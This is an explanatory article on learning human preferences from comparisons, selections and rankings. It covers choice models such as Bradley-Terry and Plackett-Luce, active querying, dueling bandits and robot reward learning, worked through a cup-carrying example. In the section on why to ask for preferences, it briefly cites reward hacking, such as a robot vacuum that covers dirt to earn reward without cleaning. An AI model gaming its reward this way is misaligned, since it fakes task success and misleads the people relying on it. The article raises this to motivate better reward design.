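# Learning from comparisons, selections and rankings: classification, bandits, reinforcement learning and robot rewards

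## What comparisons, selections and rankings are

Preference learning is machine learning from relative judgements. A person compares two or more options and says which is best. An algorithm, called the learner, uses these answers to predict others, to find the best option, or to work out what the person wants well enough for a machine to act on it. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) mentions web search, crowdsourcing and the ranking of Xbox players among the uses of preference learning. Roboticists use it to learn how an arm, a car or a walking exoskeleton should move.

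A query is the set of options in one question. The respondent is whoever answers it, usually a person but sometimes a program that stands in for one while researchers test a method. In a comparison, the respondent sees two options and says which they prefer. In a selection, they pick the best of K options. In a ranking, they put all K in order, or only the top m. When K = 2, all three are the same. Respondents sometimes want to answer "about equal", and Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe one way to handle this: each option gets half a point, which on average is the same as tossing a coin for the winner.

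### Trajectories, features and returns

Describing a robot's motion takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act from reward. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, such as the position and speed of an arm and of the cup in its gripper. An action is the command the robot carries out in that state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

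The reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the total over the trajectory. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a trajectory's score can be any function of the whole trajectory, not just a sum over steps. A common simplification is to describe each trajectory by a few features, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles, and treat the return as a weighted sum of them. The weights then express what the person cares about, and learning the reward means learning the weights.

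Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup across a table along one of three paths, each described by two features, speed and clearance from obstacles. Path A is slow and keeps well clear, so its features are (0, 1). Path B is fast and passes close, so its features are (1, 0). Path C is slow and passes close, so its features are (0, 0). A person's weights for these features are (1, 2), so clearance matters twice as much as speed. Path A's return is 1×0 + 2×1 = 2, B's is 1 and C's is 0. The learner knows the features but not the weights. The person may not be able to state the weights either, but can easily say that A is better than B, pick A out of the three, or rank them A, B, C.

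A preference for A over B means that the weighted sum is larger for A, which happens exactly when the second weight exceeds the first. Every answer cuts down the set of possible weights in this way. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so only their direction in the plane is at stake, and the learner starts with the full 360 degrees. If the respondent never errs, the three kinds of answer leave the following:

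| Answer | What follows for the weights (w₁, w₂) | Directions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: A over B | w₂ > w₁ | 180° |
| Selection: A out of A, B, C | w₂ > w₁ and w₂ > 0 | 135° |
| Ranking: A, B, C | w₂ > w₁ > 0 | 45° |

Even the ranking cannot distinguish the true weights (1, 2) from (1, 10), because both put the three paths in the same order. Telling them apart would require another path, such as one that is three times as fast as B and has no clearance. Its return would be 3 under either set of weights, which is higher than A's return of 2 under (1, 2) but lower than A's return of 10 under (1, 10).

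The weighted sum is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. The paper presents this as an example of cyclic preferences, but it looks more like a missing feature. Adding a feature that is 1 for fast, silent robots and 0 for all others, with a large negative weight, would let the weighted sum fit this person's preferences.

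### Why ask for preferences

An engineer could instead write the reward by hand. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why this often goes wrong. First, a machine may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt can simply cover the dirt. Second, a reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these two purposes are hard to balance. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a treatment problem, seem to call for an infinite penalty, but this breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to make up a finite one. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer has to decide how much each one counts relative to the others. In the cup example, that means knowing in advance that clearance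 is worth, say, twice as much as speed.

People also care about things that the programmed reward leaves out. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of simulated and real robots, asked a small panel of five volunteers to judge pairs of motion segments, with each segment's programmed return displayed above its animation. In pairs like those the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the segment with the *lower* return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

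A person could instead demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, normally assumes that the demonstrations are close to the best possible. Bıyık gives several reasons to doubt this for robots. Steering an arm with many joints by remote control is difficult, and good demonstrations may take expertise that ordinary users lack. A person might spill the cup every time they took the controls and still know at once which of two robot motions was better. People's actions also do not always match what they want. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Wirth and colleagues add that a learner that only has the expert's own trajectories gets no feedback on new ones, and so cannot improve on the expert. Demonstrations do carry a lot of information,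 though, and Bıyık's own method uses a few of them to get a rough estimate of the weights before it starts asking queries.

Having the person rate each path from 0 to 100 has two problems. First, some qualities have no natural scale. *HAPI* (2025), a project on robot facial expressions, had no absolute measure of how intense an expression was, so its participants picked the stronger of two. Second, people use the same scale differently. Some raters are more generous than others, and the same rater's standards drift over an afternoon.

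Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people each, and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that both groups could be marked in the same way. The direct comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks, even though a set of scores contains all the comparisons and more, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. For distances between cities, for example, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from scores.

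The comparison groups also finished every task sooner (31 seconds against 70 for guessing ages from photographs), but these times are for whole tasks, and part of the saving may come from having fewer answers to give. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, were matters of opinion with no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between respondents. These two tasks are the most like judging how a robot moves, and the comparison groups had only a small advantage in them (29% error against 31%, and 22% against 27%).

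Comparing items is better than scoring them when comparisons are sufficiently less noisy than scores. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), with many answers spread evenly over the items, comparing has the lower worst-case error when its noise variance, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on the range of the true scores, is less than the noise variance of scoring. This condition does not depend on the number of items or the exact number of answers.

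For robots, the claim that comparisons are better is still partly an assumption. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says that researchers ask for comparisons because they assume these are easier to give. Ratings can also work. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, as the calibration argument would predict, but rewards learned from their ratings trained a simulated arm almost as well as rewards learned from a consistent artificial rater.

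### The price

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Picking the best of six options carries at most 2.6 bits. Ranking all six carries at most 9.5 bits, since there are 720 possible orders, but it takes the respondent more effort. An answer carries much less information than these maximums if the learner could have predicted it. Unlike these answers, a demonstration supplies an action for every state it passes through.

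With robots, each of those bits can also take a long time to collect. Shankar and colleagues used recorded videos to ask ten adults with paralysis about the behaviour of an assistive robot in a kitchen. A full set of pairwise comparisons would have taken 153 queries. When the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes, participants had completed about 41, or one every 44 seconds. A questionnaire on the same preferences took them a little over four minutes.

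This is a counterexample to the idea that comparing is quick, but a limited one. Participants answered the questionnaire by choosing settings for speed, distance and notifications directly, rather than by scoring trajectories. That works only when the things people care about are already available as labelled settings. The comparison method was also exhaustive, with no selection of informative pairs. Shankar and colleagues believe that choosing queries actively would still demand too much of these users, but they did not test this.

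### Three settings

In **classification**, the learner chooses a question and sees a label. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, study the version closest to the cup. The learner can submit any vector and sees only whether the weighted sum of its entries, under the hidden weights, is positive or negative. The answer is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. To compare A with B, the learner would submit the difference of their features, (−1, 1), whose weighted sum is −1 + 2 = 1, so the true answer is "positive". The goal is to estimate the direction of the hidden weights to within a chosen distance, with a chosen probability, using as few queries as possible. A more modest goal is to predict the person's next answer, which a learner can do even when its weights are badly wrong. For example, a learner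 that settled on (1, 10) would predict every comparison among A, B and C correctly.

In a **bandit** problem, the learner faces a fixed list of options, called arms, and tries to choose the best one. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and observes which one wins, and the same pair can have different winners in different rounds. Suppose the person prefers A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model of noisy choice gives for returns of 2, 1 and 0. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe two standards of success. One is low regret, where the regret in each round is the average amount by which the best arm's chance of beating each of the two chosen arms exceeds one half. Comparing B with C adds (0.23 + 0.38)/2, or about 0.31, while comparing A with itself adds nothing and means the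 learner has settled on A. The other standard is to identify the best arm reliably after few comparisons, where every comparison counts equally, however poor the arms. Under either standard the learner can succeed without estimating the weights, but then it has no information about a fourth path.

In **reinforcement learning**, actions also affect what can happen later. The learner chooses a policy, the policy produces trajectories, and a person states preferences between them. The learner receives no numerical reward, and it succeeds if its policy tends to produce the trajectories people prefer. Suppose a robot arm's first movement takes a cup to one side of a vase or the other and cannot be undone. The person watches two finished motions and prefers the first, and the learner has to find out which of the many actions in that motion led to the preference. This is the temporal credit assignment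 problem. Wirth and colleagues regard it as the main difficulty with preferences over whole trajectories, which are otherwise the easiest kind for a person to give. One could treat each policy as an arm of a dueling bandit, but then answers about one pair of policies could not be reused for another, and the learner would need a great many comparisons.

Learning a reward for a robot borrows from classification, bandits and reinforcement learning. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) cites all three as fields where preferences had already proved useful. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison is a classification query about the hidden weights, except that a robot can only show motions it is able to perform. As in a bandit problem, answers are noisy and scarce, and the learner can choose each query based on earlier answers. However,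 the learned reward must also cover motions nobody has been shown, because the robot then has to use reinforcement learning or planning to find a policy or a path with a high return under that reward.

Experimenters do not always reach that last step. Myers and colleagues trained policies on their learned rewards in a simulated lunar lander, but considered such training infeasible and unsafe on a physical Fetch robot that was putting a banana on a shelf. For the robot, they tested how well the learned model predicted people's later rankings, which is a classification test. *CRED* (2026) did use its learned rewards on physical robots, in tabletop and navigation tasks, after participants had chosen between pairs of trajectories. The researchers fixed the true reward in advance through the task instructions so that they could measure the learned reward against it. The reported accuracy therefore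 applies to preferences that participants were given, which may be easier to recover than their own.

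## Probability models of how people choose

Real respondents contradict themselves, and a learner that rules out weights because of a mistaken answer cannot recover them. Ruling out weights after every answer would be safe only if respondents never erred. A probability model avoids this problem by giving every possible answer some probability under each candidate set of weights. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability it gives to the respondent's actual answer. In the model that roboticists commonly use, "A over B" has probability 0.731 under the weights (1, 2) and 0.269 under (2, 1). The answer favours (1, 2) by a factor of 2.7, but later answers can still outweigh it.

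### Hidden scores and noise

The oldest of these models dates from 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which have no physical unit. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, and that these impressions follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution around a typical value. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount. If their standard deviation is 1, then

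P(A over B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / √2)

where R is the hidden score (for a trajectory, its return) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because both impressions fluctuate and their variances add. For the cup paths, whose returns are 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.76.

Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the definition of the scale for a single observer. For a group of people, he had to assume it, which he thought was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way". Statisticians later built mixture models for such groups.

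Replacing the Gaussian noise with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

For a selection, the denominator has one term for every option in the query. This is the softmax formula, and economists call the model the multinomial logit.

One way to derive the formula is to give each path an alarm that goes off at a random moment, at an average rate of exp(R) per hour. The chance that A's alarm goes off first is A's rate divided by the sum of the rates. The negative logarithm of each waiting time equals the path's return R plus Gumbel noise, so the path whose alarm goes off first has the highest noisy score. The three cup paths have rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A therefore beats B with probability 7.39/10.11 = 0.731, and the respondent selects A from all three with probability 7.39/11.11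 = 0.665.

There is no strong reason to think that people's impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, but for pairs the choice of distribution hardly matters. According to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a guide for transport modellers, Gumbel noise on its standard scale has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64. Gaussian noise with the same variance would make A beat B with probability 0.709 instead of 0.731, and telling these apart would take well over a thousand answers to the same query. Gumbel noise is more practical for selections because it gives a simple formula, while Gaussian noise requires numerical integration.

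Other arguments for the formula do not depend on Gumbel noise. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several, including a proof that, under plausible constraints, Bradley-Terry is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the softmax for a person who settles for nearly the best. Among all ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average, the softmax is the most random.

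### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of selections. The respondent picks the best of the K options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks. The order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. For a ranking of only the top m, the product stops after m picks.

This construction rests on Luce's choice axiom. For any smaller set of the options that contains A, the axiom states that the chance of picking A from the full set equals the chance that the pick falls in the smaller set, multiplied by the chance of picking A when only the smaller set is on offer. In the cup example, the pick from all three paths is A or B with probability 0.910, and A is picked over B with probability 0.731, so A is picked from all three with probability 0.910 × 0.731 = 0.665. *MM Algorithms for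 Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains that Luce proved the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive strength and is chosen with probability proportional to that strength, provided that no option is certain to lose to another. In the formulas above, the strength is exp(R).

The axiom implies that A is 2.72 times as likely as B to be chosen, whatever the other options are. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hunter also proves that Plackett-Luce rankings are consistent with direct comparisons. The orders that put A above B have a total probability of 0.731, which is also the probability that a respondent who saw only A and B would choose A.

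Myers and colleagues name the Mallows model as the other common model of rankings. It starts from one central ranking instead of scores. Each order becomes less probable by a fixed factor for every pair that it reverses from the central ranking. If the central ranking is A, B, C and the factor is 0.368, the two models compare as follows:

| Order | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 |
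| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Plackett-Luce and Mallows differ only when B comes first. In Plackett-Luce, a respondent who ranks B first must still choose between A and C, and A has a large lead over C. Mallows counts only reversed pairs, so B, C, A is as likely as C, A, B. For robots, the main drawback of Mallows is that it has no scores, so fitting it to these three paths gives no prediction about a fourth. Myers and colleagues chose Plackett-Luce because it extends the multinomial logit, which roboticists already used.

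### Fitting the weights

With many answers, the learner looks for the weights that make all of them together most probable. The probabilities of independent answers multiply, so in practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is a sum:

L(w) = − Σ ln [ exp(w·f(y)) / Σ′ exp(w·f(y′)) ]

Here f(y) is the feature vector of the option the respondent picked, w·f(y) is the weighted sum of those features, and Σ′ runs over all the options y′ in that query. A ranking adds one term to the loss for each pick. Under the true weights, the comparison "A over B" adds 0.313 to the loss, the selection of A adds 0.408, and the ranking A, B, C adds 0.721.

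If the data are all comparisons and each option's score is a weighted sum of its features, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood is logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits this version of the model to A. Springall. A neural network can replace the weighted sum without any other change to the loss. A Bayesian learner multiplies the same likelihoods by a prior and keeps a distribution over the weights.

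Fitting a separate score to each option, without features, requires enough comparisons between the options. For every way of dividing them into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one from the other. Otherwise the scores grow without limit. Hunter fitted Plackett-Luce to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, but first had to remove four drivers who had come last in every race they entered. The cup weights have the same problem after the single answer "A over B", because the likelihood keeps rising as w₂ − w₁ grows. A prior that makes large weights improbable, such as the Gaussian prior of Myers and colleagues, prevents this.

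No number of answers can reveal a **constant added to every return**. If every return rises by 5, the numerator and denominator of each formula grow by the same factor, so every probability stays the same.

The **scale** of the returns also cannot be recovered when the amount of noise is unknown. Jeon and colleagues write the softmax with exp(βR) in place of exp(R), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Only the product of β and the weights affects the answers, so a careful person with mild preferences answers exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. Researchers commonly set β to 1 and measure returns in units of noise. Thurstone similarly took one specimen's typical value as zero and its spread as the unit.

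Once the unit is fixed, noise helps distinguish the weights (1, 2) from (1, 10), which an error-free ranking of the cup paths could not do. Someone with the first weights chooses A over B 73% of the time, and someone with the second does so more than 99.9% of the time, so repeated answers can be used to tell them apart.

Hunter describes two models that allow for the answer "about equal". In Rao and Kupper's model, the respondent declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. With a threshold of about 0.4, A beats B with probability 0.644, B beats A with probability 0.197, and they tie with probability 0.159. When ties are excluded, the odds of A over B rise from 2.72 to 3.27, because the threshold turns a larger share of B's wins than of A's into ties. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning,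 which leaves the odds at 2.72. Both models make ties most likely between equally good options, so a tie is evidence that two returns are close.

### How much one answer carries

A comparison can give at most 1 bit of information, a selection from six options 2.58 bits, and a ranking of six options 9.49 bits. Each maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. The ranking's maximum is also the sum of the maximums for its five successive picks, which are 2.58, 2.32, 2, 1.58 and 1 bits.

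The answer to a comparison of two paths provides the maximum of one bit of information only if the respondent makes no errors and the learner assigns both answers equal probability. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1). Before the respondent compares A and B, each answer has probability one half, so the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. Knowing the weights would still leave 0.84 bits of uncertainty, because the respondent picks the worse path 27% of the time. The answer therefore provides only 0.16 bits of information about the weights.

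Adding path C slightly reduces the information in a selection, to 0.146 bits. About 9% of picks go to C, which has the same return under both candidates, so those picks don't help tell the candidates apart. A full ranking of the three paths provides 0.178 bits. C would be more useful for testing something else, such as whether the person values speed at all.

A learner built for comparisons can use rankings by splitting each one into pairs, a method called **rank breaking**. The order A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C, and a ranking of six items becomes 15 pairs. If the respondent follows Plackett-Luce, each pair has the correct Bradley-Terry probability, by Hunter's consistency result. The estimated scores therefore approach the true ones with enough rankings, although this generally takes more rankings than fitting the full ranking likelihood.

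Rank breaking discards the fact that the pairs came from a single answer. A learner that treats the pairs as independent becomes too confident, because fifteen independent comparisons could carry up to 15 bits, far more than the 9.49 bits of the ranking they came from. Treating the pairs as independent also allows cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which are impossible in a ranking. In the cup example, three independent comparisons would form a cycle about 13% of the time.

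The choice of pairs also matters, because keeping only neighbours in the ranking to avoid redundancy biases the scores. In the table's Plackett-Luce figures, A ranks above B 69.7% of the time when they are neighbours, compared with 73.1% across all rankings.

### Near-duplicate options

Suppose the robot offers A and B together with A′, which follows A's route a centimetre to one side. Someone who wants speed has no new reason to give up B. The softmax nevertheless lowers B's probability from 0.269 to 0.155, because it counts A′ as a fully separate option. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example from transport. Half the travellers go by car and half by bus. If red and blue buses are then counted as separate options, the predicted share of car travellers falls to a third.

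The problem comes from assuming that noise is independent across options. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, only models that assume this have the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But whatever makes A look good at a given moment will make A′ look good too, so their noise is strongly correlated. Thurstone's full law included a correlation between the two impressions, which he dropped in the simpler versions. Nested logit models restore some of this correlation by grouping similar options.

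Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the prediction on people. Participants recruited online chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw an equally short path on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first one there. Under the softmax, the share going left should fall to 23%, but 41% of this group went left. The sample was small (37 people in the second group) and participants chose from a drawing, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

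Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, which divides the exponentiated return of each path by a measure of how many similar paths surround it. LESS predicted 47.5% for the second group, which the data did not rule out. It requires a choice of features for judging similarity, and when simulated people followed the softmax, it recovered their preferences less well than the softmax did.

Near-duplicates can also corrupt the learned reward. In a hypothetical example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. When people choose among two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular message gets 30% of the selections and the other message gets 40%. A softmax fitted to these selections scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3). If people instead compare one message of each kind, 60% choose the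 popular kind, and the fitted scores are in the right order.

The same thing happened when they trained a reward model on answers to a factual question from two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the respondents, who preferred GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted about 70% of later choices correctly when each query contained one answer from each chatbot. With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The experiment used only one question, simulated respondents and deliberately lopsided queries. But it shows that a larger query can mislead a learner whose model of choice is wrong, even though each choice could in principle carry more bits.

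*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related reversal with synthetic preferences. A policy trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning chatbots on preferences, favoured option B over option R when these were the only two options. When the data included a third option, the policy chose R almost every time. Here independence fails in the final policy, rather than in the ratio between two choice probabilities.

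### Demonstrations as selections

Jeon and colleagues apply the softmax to many kinds of human behaviour besides answers to explicit queries. They treat behaviour as a reward-rational choice, meaning that the person approximately maximises reward when choosing from a set of options, which may be implicit. The learner needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option means as a robot trajectory. For example, someone who switches a robot off chooses a trajectory that stops there over the one the robot was about to complete, and the learner can treat this as an ordinary comparison.

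A demonstration is then a selection from all the trajectories the person could have shown. If A, B and C were the only possible paths, demonstrating A would have a likelihood of 0.665, the same as selecting it from the three. With a thousand possible paths, a demonstration could carry up to about 10 bits of information. A learner can combine demonstrations, comparisons and rankings by adding terms for each to the same loss.

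Researchers had reached the same formula another way, in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as giving a demonstration the probability exp(return)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories. Dynamic programming can compute Z in small problems with discrete states. In continuous problems, the learner has to estimate Z from a sample of trajectories.

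Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may have the wrong implicit set. If someone spills the cup because they cannot steer the arm, a smooth path was never really available to them. A learner that includes that path among the options will conclude that the person minds spills less than they do.

Near-duplicates are also unavoidable in demonstrations. An engineer can keep them out of a query, but every demonstrated path has countless neighbours that differ by a millimetre. Bobu and colleagues point out that the softmax learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. In their experiment, twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, and the researchers estimated Z from different random samples of trajectories. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, inferences from a single demonstration were more consistent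 with LESS than with the softmax when the samples held 100 trajectories or fewer. The difference disappeared with larger samples. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations and used small samples, the softmax was more consistent. The experiment could not show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

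## Preferences as a classification problem

When a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of its features, someone prefers A to B exactly when w·(f(A) − f(B)) is positive. In the cup example, the answer "A over B" labels the feature difference (−1, 1) positive, so clearance has a larger weight than speed.

The vectors x for which w·x is positive form a halfspace, which is one side of a line when there are two features and one side of a plane when there are three. Learning the direction of the weights is the same as learning this halfspace from labelled examples, one of the oldest problems in machine learning. The boundary always passes through the origin because a constant added to every return cancels out in a comparison. This makes comparisons easier to learn from than some other questions. Answering "Is this path acceptable?" requires comparing the return with an unknown threshold, which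 moves the boundary away from the origin. A respondent's bias towards whichever path they saw first also moves the boundary.

### Ranking objects and ranking labels

*Learning from preferences*, an overview of the field, distinguishes two tasks. In object ranking, the preferences stay fixed and the set of options changes. Each option, such as a robot trajectory, has features, so the learner can rank options it has never seen. In label ranking, the options stay fixed and the context changes. For example, a robot might always choose between handing over a cup, putting it on the table and waiting, but the best ranking of these options depends on how busy the person is and how far away they are sitting. The features describe the situation, not the options. Some reinforcement learning methods use label ranking to improve a policy, with states as the contexts and actions as the labels.

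Label ranking also reduces to learning a halfspace. Suppose a robot has three options, the two context features are (1, 0.5), and the person would rather the robot hand over the cup than wait. The learner puts the context in the block for "hand over", its negative in the block for "wait", and zeros in the block for the third option. This gives the vector (1, 0.5, 0, 0, −1, −0.5), which gets a positive label. The learned weight vector also has six entries, two for each option. To rank the options in a new context, the learner takes the dot product of the context with each option's two weights and sorts the options by the resulting scores.

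Both constructions give every option a score. The alternative is to learn the preference relation directly, with a classifier that takes two options and predicts the winner. This is more flexible because it can represent options that nobody can rank against each other. But its predictions can form cycles, and a second step must then find the order that agrees with as many predictions as possible. For label ranking, the usual version trains one classifier for each pair of labels (45 for ten labels) and orders the labels by their total votes. A robot planning a path needs a number to maximise, so reward learning nearly always uses scores.

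### Losses for pairs and for lists

A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. According to *Learning from preferences*, Herbrich and colleagues trained one on pairwise preferences in 1998, and Joachims later used clicks to learn to rank search results, assuming that users preferred a clicked result to its unclicked neighbours. The method, now called RankSVM, finds the shortest weight vector w for which w·x is at least 1 on every preferred difference x. When the answers conflict, it adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − w·x) for each difference that falls short.

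The ranking A, B, C requires w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1, w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that satisfies all three is (1, 2). This matches the true weights only by luck, because someone with the weights (1, 10) would give the same ranking, and RankSVM would return (1, 2) for them too. Logistic regression would need a prior to return any weights here.

RankNet, developed for web search, scores each item with a neural network and applies the logistic loss to the difference between two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a network in place of the weighted sum. Tesauro's comparison training used the same basic design in 1989. Two identical copies of a network evaluated the two options during training, and one copy was enough to score a single option afterwards.

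RankSVM and RankNet use pairwise losses, which break each ranking into comparisons. A listwise loss treats the whole list as one example. ListNet, for example, uses a softmax to turn reference scores into each item's probability of coming first, does the same with the model's scores, and penalises the mismatch between the two distributions. When a respondent only picks a favourite, there are no reference scores, but the learner can put all the reference probability on the favourite. ListNet's loss then becomes the negative log-likelihood of that selection. The negative log-likelihood of a full ranking under the Plackett-Luce model is another listwise loss.

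The choice of loss affects how much each answer counts. A ranking of 20 options adds 190 terms to a pairwise loss but only 19 to the Plackett-Luce loss. When a learner trains on both rankings and single comparisons, a few long rankings can therefore dominate the total loss unless it reweights them.

### Bisecting the circle

These losses say what to do with answers once they are in. When the learner can also choose the queries, it needs far fewer of them. With two features, the unknown is a direction on a circle, and an error-free answer rules out half of the circle. A good query is one whose boundary cuts the remaining arc in the middle. The true cup weights, (1, 2), point in the direction 63.4°, and seven such queries go as follows:

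| Query | Question about the weights | Answer | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is w₂ > w₁? | Yes | 45° to 225° |
| 2 | Is w₁ + w₂ > 0? | Yes | 45° to 135° |
| 3 | Is w₁ > 0? | Yes | 45° to 90° |
| 4 | Is w₂ > 2.41 w₁? | No | 45° to 67.5° |
| 5 | Is w₂ > 1.50 w₁? | Yes | 56.3° to 67.5° |
| 6 | Is w₂ > 1.87 w₁? | Yes | 61.9° to 67.5° |
| 7 | Is w₂ > 2.11 w₁? | No | 61.9° to 64.7° |

Seven answers show that clearance counts between 1.87 and 2.11 times as much as speed. The remaining arc is 360/2⁷ = 2.8° wide, so its midpoint is within 1.4° of the true direction. With random queries, the arc left after m answers would average 360/(m + 1) degrees, so it would take about 127 answers to reach 2.8°. In general, bisection needs about log₂(π/ε) answers to come within ε radians of the true direction, while random queries need a number proportional to 1/ε.

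The respondent does not see these questions about weights. Query 1 compares path A with path B, and query 3 compares B with C. Query 2 compares C with a path that is both fast and clear of obstacles, (1, 1). Query 4 needs a path that is 2.41 times as fast as B and has no clearance, to compare with A.

Plain bisection cannot recover from a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues keep both halves of the circle. Their learner starts with a uniform belief over the circle, finds a line through the centre with half the belief on each side, and makes the corresponding query. If each answer is wrong with probability p, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief on the side the answer favours by 2(1 − p) and the belief on the other side by 2p. The factor of 2 arises because the two answers were equally likely beforehand.

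With p = 0.2 the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4. Suppose the respondent gets the third query wrong, and says that they prefer C to B. The table below follows the belief in the 45° sector that contains the true direction:

| Query | Boundary | Answer | Belief in the sector from 45° to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 12.5% |
| 1 | 45° | Right | 20% |
| 2 | 135° | Right | 32% |
| 3 | 90° | Wrong | 13% |
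| 4 | 116.8° | Right | 20% |
| 5 | 100.2° | Right | 33% |
| 6 | 89.7° | Right | 52% |

The mistake delays the learner by two rounds. By the sixth query the boundary has moved back to 89.7°, so that query nearly repeats the one the respondent got wrong, although the algorithm does not flag the earlier answer as suspicious.

A more obvious remedy is to ask each bisection query several times and take the majority answer. With p = 0.2, getting all seven queries right with 95% probability requires asking each one 13 times, for 91 answers in total. Repetition also scales worse. Chen and colleagues show that, for a failure probability of δ, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) × (log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) answers, while their method needs on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ).

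That theorem is of little practical use for a person answering a few dozen queries, because its constants are loose. At this example's accuracy and confidence, it guarantees that about 320 answers are enough, while simple repetition needs only 91. The method itself probably needs far fewer than 320. An answer with a 20% error rate carries at most 0.28 bits, so any method needs at least about 25 answers.

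### From two features to many

With more features, the direction of the weights is a point on a sphere, and the query that halves the remaining region becomes hard to compute. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call dimension coupling, which operates only on circles.

Suppose the person also cares about smoothness and has the weights (1, 2, 2). The learner first uses only queries that compare equally smooth paths. The smoothness weight then has no effect on the answers, so bisecting the circle of speed and clearance finds the direction (0.45, 0.89), which is (1, 2) scaled to length 1. The learner then treats this direction as a single feature and pairs it with smoothness. On this second circle the true coordinates are (2.24, 2), and bisection finds their direction. Combining the two results gives (0.33, 0.67, 0.67), which is (1, 2, 2) scaled to length 1. Each circle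 replaces two features with one, so d features take d − 1 circles.

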